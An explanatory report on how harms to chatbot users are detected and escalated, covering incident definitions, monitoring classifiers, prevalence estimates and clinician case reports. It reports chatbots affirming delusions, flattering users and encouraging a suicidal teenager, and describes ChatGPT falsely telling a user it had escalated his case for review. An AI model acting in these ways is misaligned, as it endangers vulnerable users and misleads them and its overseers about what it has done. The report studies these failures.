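# Harm to users as a trigger for AI governance review: how harms from deployed systems are detected, recorded and escalated

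## What counts as harm to a user, and how harm leads to a review

Harm to users is one reason a company, a regulator or a court may reassess an AI system already in use. Developers of large AI systems test them before release by measuring how they handle set tasks and by red teaming, in which people attack a system to provoke bad behaviour. These tests cover failures that someone anticipated, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), they miss behaviour that emerges only in real use, hostile attacks, and uses that nobody foresaw. Red teaming does find rare and severe weaknesses, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges, but it is expensive and can miss whole classes of risk, including behaviour that develops over time.

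A tester may ask a chatbot one question about suicide and grade the reply. But the people whose suicides made the news between 2024 and 2026 had often confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Harm to a user in a conversation that long is evidence about the system that no earlier assessment had.

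In this report, the *user* is the person who uses a deployed system directly. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or model and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses a provider's system in its own product or work, such as a clinic whose appointment assistant runs on another company's model. A *signal* is an unconfirmed indication that a system may be harming users, such as a complaint or a worrying conversation that a filter picks out. An *incident* is an event or series of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm and shows a failure that could recur. A *governance review* is a formal reassessment of whether, and on what conditions, a system may stay in use. Ordinary repairs, such as an engineer patching a bad answer, are not governance reviews because they don't reassess whether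 the system should stay in use.

### Kinds of harm

Physical harm covers injury, illness and death. The suicides just mentioned are the most serious examples, and plaintiffs in wrongful-death lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Psychological harm covers distress and damage to mental health, such as depression that worsens over months of talking with an AI companion. Two American lawyers suffered financial harm after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, as Popchanovska and colleagues recount, a federal court ordered them and their firm to pay a penalty. A user loses privacy if an assistant repeats her medical details to a stranger. A recruitment chatbot that rejects an applicant because of her age violates her rights.

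Taxonomies of AI harm differ in how they divide it. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, distinguish nine types, including loss of autonomy and damage to reputation, and allow one incident to involve several. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses fewer, broader categories. Its scheme, set out by Perset and Aranda (2024) in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, counts harm to mental health as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. Perset and Aranda also note that psychological harm is harder to assess and quantify than physical harm. A broken arm shows on an X-ray and can be dated, but there is no equivalent scan or date for a chatbot's contribution to a worsening depression, which causes most of the difficulty in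 detecting and judging such cases.

Harm to a user differs from harm that a user does to other people. Someone who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is a user, but the pensioner may never have used the system. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, accepts both kinds of case. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, classify the fraud as misuse, which they note can happen even when the tool works exactly as its makers intended. They may call the fraudster the "deployer", a word that elsewhere in this field usually means an organisation. The two kinds of harm also leave different evidence, because a harmed user or her family has a reason to complain, whereas a fraudster hides. When Mengesha and colleagues studied whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per use, they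 had to label both trends unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Some cases involve both kinds of harm, as when a user in crisis kills a relative and then himself.

### Events and standing conditions

Some harms to users happen at a specific time, such as an overdose taken after a conversation with a chatbot. Others are *standing conditions*, which are continuing harms spread over many users, with no single event that marks their start or end. For example, a chatbot may flatter and agree a little too readily with millions of people, some of whom slowly lose their grip on reality or withdraw from their friends.

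Incident archives handle such conditions badly, as their editors acknowledge. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as "eventy". Two years after the database launched, its review queue had a backlog of reports that did not meet that definition. The database now has a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Atherton and McGregor also classify aggregate studies as issues if they report a pattern without identifiable events. In practice, some patterns are still recorded as incidents. The database's *Incident 975* covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors, in a single entry based on one news article. The OECD's incident monitor likewise treats a nationwide pattern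 as a single incident in its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth*.

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of harms described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries each covered a whole population. In the OECD monitor, they found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

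They then combined OpenAI's published figures on suicidal conversations with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. This gave roughly 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025 in which a chatbot responded badly to a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The figure assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and most of the poor replies it counts presumably led to no injury. But even if it were ten times too high, there would still be 400,000 such conversations, compared with a dozen database entries. The researchers conclude that for harms this private, surveys and company data have to replace incident reports. The mismatch also makes it hard to set thresholds for review, since a rule that requires a certain number of reported events may never trigger one.

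### Three definitions of an AI incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over whether harm must actually have happened. Wei and Heim adopted a working definition that includes both harmful events and near misses.

The OECD defines an AI *incident* as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. If the events could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, Perset and Aranda call them an AI *hazard*, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

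The AI Incident Database uses a lower threshold. Its incidents are "alleged harm or near harm" events affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system "is implicated". An allegation in a public source is enough, and the editors do not rule on whether it is true. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped to set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count as near harm.

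The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is a public collection of cases drawn from media, legal and research reports. Under its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, an incident is a sudden event that has come to public attention. It must amount to a disruption, a loss, an emergency or a crisis, and it must have caused harm or be capable of causing it. Potential harm is enough here too, but an event is less likely to qualify if it stays secret or develops slowly.

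An invented case shows the differences. A woman tells a chatbot that her heart medicine makes her tired, and over several evenings the chatbot encourages her to stop taking it. She decides to stop, but her brother happens to visit and talks her out of it before she misses a dose. The table covers this case and three variations. In every row except the last, a newspaper reports the story.

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository |
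|---|---|---|---|
| The brother intervenes in time | Hazard, as a near miss | Incident, as near harm | Incident with potential harm, if the episode counts as an emergency or crisis |
| She stops the medicine and falls ill | Incident | Incident | Incident with actual harm |
| The chatbot's own safeguard withdraws the advice before she acts | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually no incident | Doubtful: there was hardly a disruption or a loss |
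| The brother intervenes and nobody publishes the story | Hazard by definition, but the monitor has no news report to find | No entry without a public source | No incident, because the event never became public |

The AIAAIC column involves some guesswork. Persuasion that takes several evenings is not obviously "sudden", so a strict reader could leave the case out. The OECD classification in the top row is also uncertain. If the episode left the woman badly distressed, that is psychological harm, and the case would count as an incident rather than a hazard.

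The case in the last row is probably the most common. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system had a part in it, make a record that survives, and pass it to a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. Dramatic harms to articulate English speakers pass these filters most easily. The size of a database therefore reflects how its operators collect incidents more than how much harm occurs. When Mengesha and colleagues compared two databases, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, which people had submitted and editors had checked, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and can list one event twice if the articles appear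 more than four days apart.

Statutes use narrower categories, such as "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, because legal duties depend on them.

### From signal to outside report

Suppose the brother writes to the company that runs the chatbot. His message is a signal. Staff look for the conversation, check his account against it and open a record of which version of the chatbot was running, what it wrote, what the woman decided and what stopped her. They compare the case, alone and together with similar ones, against a *threshold*, which is the severity, number or rate of harms at which a stated action becomes due. If the case crosses the threshold, they *escalate* it, which means they pass it to someone with more authority or a different duty. That person or committee decides whether to hold a governance review, in which reviewers decide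 whether the chatbot stays as it is, changes, loses a feature or comes off the market. The company also informs anyone outside it who needs to know, such as a regulator or, in an emergency, a family member or the police. Real cases often don't follow this order. A company may have to notify an authority of a death before anyone has established the cause, and a lawsuit can be both the first signal and the start of outside scrutiny.

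### Why a review need not wait for proof of fault

None of these steps depends on showing that the company did something wrong. In the AI Incident Database, a system is "implicated" if the particular harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to apply this test, which leaves open whether the developer broke the law, whether the product had a technical defect, and how responsibility divides among the developer, the deployer and the user. Courts settle those questions to decide who pays, but they can take years, and a review has to decide in the meantime whether other people should go on using the system.

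A review may also find that nobody was at fault. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who models a system as a set of linked functions whose everyday performance varies. Occasionally these variations combine to cause an accident even though no single part has failed. In the medicine case, three ordinary things might have combined: the woman left out her diagnosis, the chatbot remembered her earlier complaints about side effects, and it had a general instruction to be supportive. An inquiry that looked only for someone to blame would find no one, and the same combination could recur with another user. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as a precedent, and partly credits the safety of flying to the industry's continual examination of itself. Fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

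Abercrombie and colleagues observe that developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge harm, because doing so adds to their legal and commercial exposure. Companies would presumably open fewer reviews if opening one counted as admitting harm.

There are reasonable arguments against acting on unproven harm. People in distress turn to chatbots, and some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. With hundreds of millions of users, such coincidences are certain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies a stricter test, under which the harm must link directly to a consequence of the AI system's behaviour. By the AI Incident Database's own account, not all its incidents pass. Reviews can also do harm if they lead to restrictions on a system that helps more people than it hurts. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad replies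 to users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the conversations themselves rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. On these figures, chatbots became less dangerous to talk to, but a reviewer who saw only the rising total would conclude the opposite.

These objections mainly concern how much evidence each measure needs. A company can open a review when a link between the system and the harm is plausible, and reserve heavier measures, such as withdrawing the product, for when it has stronger evidence of that link.

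## Detecting harm in conversations and logs

A company has to notice harm before it can review a chatbot for it, but people send chatbots millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) note in *Clio*, their paper on a log-analysis tool built at Anthropic, that no human team could analyse that many. Providers therefore leave most of the searching to software. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered system in which fast filters screen messages as they pass, slower programs re-examine what the filters flag, other programs periodically search stored logs, and people check the alerts.

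### From instant filters to human readers

The filters are mostly *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm" or "no concern". They run while the user waits, so they have to be fast, and they usually classify a single message or exchange. Their advantage is that a flag at this stage can still change what the user reads next. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it now reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models.

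Anthropic's staff found odd mistakes when they compared their safety classifiers with ratings from a larger model, which they treated as correct. The classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation of it, and they flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes. These classifiers were meant to detect users who break the rules, which is probably easier than detecting users who are in trouble.

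The slower checks can use a larger model and more of the conversation, since nobody is waiting for the result. They remove many false alarms, but they can't recover a conversation that the first filter missed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a study of Claude conversations. A small model first discarded chats it judged irrelevant to the study, and a larger model rated the rest in detail. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the chats with moderate or severe warning signs, so roughly a tenth would never reach the larger model.

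Periodic log analysis covers many users at once, so it can reveal patterns that don't appear in any single conversation. The results inform decisions about the product, but usually come too late to help the users whose conversations were analyzed. Human reviewers can weigh context that software gets wrong, such as whether a user is planning a death or writing a novel about one. However, they are slow and mostly read conversations that the software selects for them.

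All of these methods work on text. If a user stops writing, the log doesn't show whether she recovered, lost interest or came to harm. The evidence may also be split between several companies. A deployer such as a clinic knows its patients, while the provider may hold only some of the text, or none if the contract forbids storing it. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic excludes organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements even from safety investigations.

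### Harm that builds over many turns

A filter that checks one message at a time can detect danger in the words of that message but can miss danger that depends on earlier messages. Park, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, recount the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. He asked the bot what it would think if he could "come home right now", and it answered "please do, my sweet king". A filter for abusive language would catch neither line. To understand what "home" meant, a reader would have needed to know the earlier conversation, in which he had talked of leaving this world to be with the bot.

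In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built conversations that worsen gradually in this way. They began with 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A language model varied the people's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, then wrote the user's messages to follow clinical descriptions of how each condition develops. In one scenario a young child, Mia, tells the chatbot "You're my secret best friend, okay?" Then she is late for ballet because she would rather chat. By the end her hands shake when the bot is unavailable, and she threatens to smash her iPad. A filter might react to the threat, but by then Mia has reached chronic dependence under the clinical model.

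The researchers ran the scenarios on four chatbot models, producing 157,054 turns, and had another model judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely. About 37% of the classified replies made harm more likely. The models handled early distress worse than open crisis. At the first stage, the share of helpful replies ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the model. GPT-5, the best of the four, rose from 76% to 93% by the fourth stage. But at the most extreme stage, which only the homicide scenarios reached, the other three models did much worse than at the stage before.

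This experiment tested chatbots' replies, not the filters that monitor them. The users were simulated, and the judging model received a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could not assess the cumulative effect of the replies. But a filter has to work with the same vague early messages, and there is little reason to expect them to be easier for a filter to interpret than for a chatbot.

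Park and colleagues looked for the drift inside the model. As a language model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, including those it doesn't choose. Their method, GAUGE, tracks these probabilities for a list of emotional words. It first uses dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful to learn which of these words tend to become more likely in the harmful ones, and stores the result as a list of weights, λ. For each new reply, it averages the word scores into a second list, *z*, and calculates the cosine similarity of λ and *z*. A high value means that the reply's pattern of emotional-word probabilities resembles the pattern in harmful dialogues, even if the reply contains no alarming word. GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time.

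The experiment compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen harmful dialogue above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, reached 0.59, and GAUGE's best version reached 0.67. ToxicBERT, a filter for abusive language, scored 0.34, so it usually rated the safe dialogue as more toxic. Even GAUGE's best version ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly, which makes it too weak to trigger anything serious on its own. The experiment shows that GAUGE can detect harm without harsh words, but each test dialogue was a single exchange, so it doesn't show whether GAUGE can follow a decline over weeks. A sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may also raise the score as a harmful one would.

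After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company conceded that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). GPT-5, released that month, was better at recognising mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped to test it, told the reporters that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" in this area.

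OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. A specialised model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. For example, a question about medicine doses may look harmless without a note that the same user talked about dying last week. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were spread over separate conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses were still unsafe. The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they may miss a user who is slowly becoming convinced of a delusion or dependent on the chatbot.

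### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to find patterns that nobody thought to search for. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. The standard k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the descriptions into groups, and another model reads samples from each group and gives it a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so analysts can move from a broad heading such as writing assistance down to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy.

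The analyst sees the groups and their summaries but not the conversations. Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, deletes any group with too few conversations or accounts, and uses a final model to remove summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to do often.

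In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. The same method could in principle reveal an ongoing problem, such as thousands of users telling a chatbot that nobody else understands them. However, the safety cases that Tamkin and colleagues published concern people misusing Claude, so they are not direct evidence of how well Clio finds people whom Claude is harming.

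Clio is also unsuited to rare events, as its developers acknowledge. A single conversation that ends in a death does not form a group, and the privacy rules would delete a group that small anyway. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can link these results to individual accounts, and a few designated employees may read conversations that the company has flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic says that it takes no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

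Clio does not guarantee privacy, even with every protection switched on. Its developers tested privacy empirically because formal mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might still be extracted from summaries like Clio's.

### How common the warning signs are

Log analysis can also estimate *prevalence*, the share of users or conversations that show a given sign in a given period. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such estimates.

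| Sign | Source | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages |
| Suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users (explicit signs); 0.05% of messages (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% of conversations |
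| Severe vulnerability of the user | Sharma and colleagues | About 0.3% of conversations |
| User apparently acted on a distorted view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% of conversations |

OpenAI published its figures in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Adding the three groups together would count some people twice, because one user can be both suicidal and strongly attached to the chatbot. OpenAI called the numbers initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improve, and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

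These percentages describe the state of the users but not its cause. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since by some estimates 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But those estimates cover everyone who might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted people who showed possible symptoms in one week. Figures for all users can also hide differences between age groups. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use by October 2026.

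Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring the chatbot's own contribution. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. They mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, on a four-point scale from none to severe, because transcripts rarely show directly that it has happened. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one group of these conversations, users believed they were under surveillance and Claude told them that this was "CONFIRMED".

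At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day. The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who discuss their personal lives with the chatbot.

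In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would still count as agreement. The severe rates could therefore be quite inaccurate. The researchers point out that the figures for users who acted on a distorted belief are probably too low, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice seldom return to the chatbot to say so.

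To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any model. A rise like this would be a good reason to open a review, but reviewers could not tell from it alone which version to withdraw.

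In the same feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that looked for harm among badly rated conversations would therefore tend to miss these conversations, and one that trained its models on the ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. The amount of use may be a better signal. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A company can measure use without reading conversations, but heavy use may not be the cause of these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

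### Why most alarms can be false

Warning signs this rare cause a problem familiar from medical screening. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of at-risk people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else it does not flag. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 0.15% of whom are at risk, and its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

There are 1,500 people at risk. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 flags, only about 12% are right. In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct flags is

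*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 1,000, so 57% of the flags are correct. The gain comes almost entirely from wrongly flagging fewer of the healthy majority, which is so large that even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

A second check helps for the same reason. If another, equally accurate classifier checks the 11,335 flagged users and its errors are independent of the first one's, it keeps 1,215 of the people at risk and only about 100 of the others. About 92% of the remaining flags are right, but the number of at-risk people missed rises from 150 to 285. Real classifiers do worse because they process the same text and may both misclassify an ambiguous joke.

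At ChatGPT's size in October 2025, the first classifier on its own would flag about 9 million people a week. If each case took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. A higher threshold would flag fewer people but miss more of those at risk. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

Classifier errors also distort the prevalence figures. If no users were at risk, a classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would still flag 0.15% of them, the same rate that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. A company can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flagged and unflagged conversations, but it would need to know its specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its measurement, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms inflate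 the figures or missed cases lower them. Comparisons over time are more reliable if the method stays the same, because its errors then stay roughly the same too.

### Who reads the flagged conversations

Monitoring software detects only the kinds of harm it is set up to find. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, report that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, and so did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. One of the first signs came in March, in emails that users sent to the company's leaders. By November 2025, OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

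In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Over about a month, ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of the transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so by October 2025 the company had software that could recognise such a case. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT made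 what Adler calls false promises, telling him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag.

Little is public about the people who read flagged conversations at OpenAI. The company has written that if it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", as Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. In 2026 the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described "a tiny group" assigned to search through millions of messages that could not keep up with the disturbing content. Given the false-alarm arithmetic, such a backlog would be expected at a service of this size unless the filters that select conversations for the team were extremely precise.

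A much larger group reads conversations to improve ChatGPT's answers, for example by making them less flattering. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate replies to real users, sometimes with the whole conversation in front of them. Finding users in danger is not the project's stated purpose, and the contractors don't see usernames, so they could not identify a suicidal user whose conversation they came across.

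Cox presents the practice as a major privacy risk, because people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend and most probably don't realise that a stranger may read what they write. OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before the text reaches reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Al-Sibai describes public fury when people learned that OpenAI scans conversations and may pass some to the police.

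The objection is stronger for safety review than for quality rating, because a reviewer must be able to identify a user to help them. False alarms also expose the conversations of people who don't need help. In the example with 99% specificity, staff would read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were not at risk to find 1,350 who were. Some users might stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew staff could read their conversations, and the company would then miss the people it was trying to find. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading distressing material all day can harm the reviewers.

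A company needs people to read some conversations to find out how often its classifiers are wrong. A modest sample is enough, and the company can remove names from it. Reading an identifiable user's conversation is more intrusive, and the case for it is strongest when the suspected danger is grave and an automatic second check has already removed most of the false alarms.

### Failures that people notice first

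Monitoring software also misses failures unrelated to private distress. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest. The monitors for generative AI services also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

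Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as evidence of gaps in automatic detection. The figure supports that, but it can't be read as the share of harms to users that monitoring misses, because the incidents were technical faults and not injuries to users. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, about half involved slow or failing services, and 36% were failed deployments, such as a customized model that did not go live on time. In the remaining 14.5%, the service appeared to work but returned bad output, such as when content filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Part of the detection gap may also have closed since, because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

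Bad outputs are the closest to the harms in this report. A server crash produces an error that a monitor can count, but the software registers a fluent but wrong reply as a success. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who identified and reported these cases.

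## Learning of harm from users, families and clinicians

If a man stops taking his medication on a chatbot's advice and relapses three weeks later, the provider's logs may contain the advice but not the relapse, and by then he may have deleted the app. Other harm happens while the user is still chatting, but in parts of his life that he doesn't write about. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbots' safety for mental health, points to compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can all occur even when nothing in the transcript is overtly unsafe. Timestamps might show that a user is awake at four every morning, but only his wife knows that he has stopped seeing his friends.

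### Who reports, and who is missing

The most direct way to report harm is through a report button or a complaint to the company. Staff can match the report to a conversation and a version of the model, which outsiders usually can't do. However, people have to notice that something is wrong and connect it with the chatbot before they can report it. A user who believes that a chatbot has helped him to overturn physics sees no reason to complain, and his relatives may have no account to report from. The public rarely sees these reports, because vendors treat user feedback as sensitive commercial data, according to Reiter in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*.

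The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has received numerous inquiries since 2023 from chatbot users and especially from their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He wants clinicians to publish case reports, which describe a single patient in detail and can include facts that chat logs lack. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration, and not the primary cause of the psychosis. Case reports leave out people who never reach a clinician, and patients whose clinicians don't ask about chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, warns that a chatbot may have given a patient new ideas about himself that the psychiatrist doesn't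 know about.

Østergaard's group searched the health records of 53,974 people treated by the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company when lonely.

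The search could find patients who would never have complained to anyone. But it missed people outside psychiatric care, and patients whose chatbot use was not recorded because staff did not ask about it systematically. Entries describing possible harm became more frequent over time. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of chatbots, and that he thinks the 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg". The study does not show that chatbots caused the deterioration, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without them.

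User forums contain the parts of conversations that users choose to show. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, collected 35,390 screenshots that 10,149 users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They coded 2,000 by hand and had GPT-4o code the rest. They classed 29.3% as showing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. About a third of these showed harassment and violence, including sexual advances that continued after the user had refused. In a further quarter, Replika broke the rules of a relationship, for example by ignoring a user's distress or claiming to have been unfaithful.

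The 29.3% is a share of screenshots, not of conversations. People post what shocks or amuses them, and some had tried to provoke the chatbot by giving it virtual weapons. The coding also describes what Replika wrote, which may not have hurt anyone. The forum leaves out users who are ashamed of their conversations, don't use Reddit, or don't know that anything is wrong.

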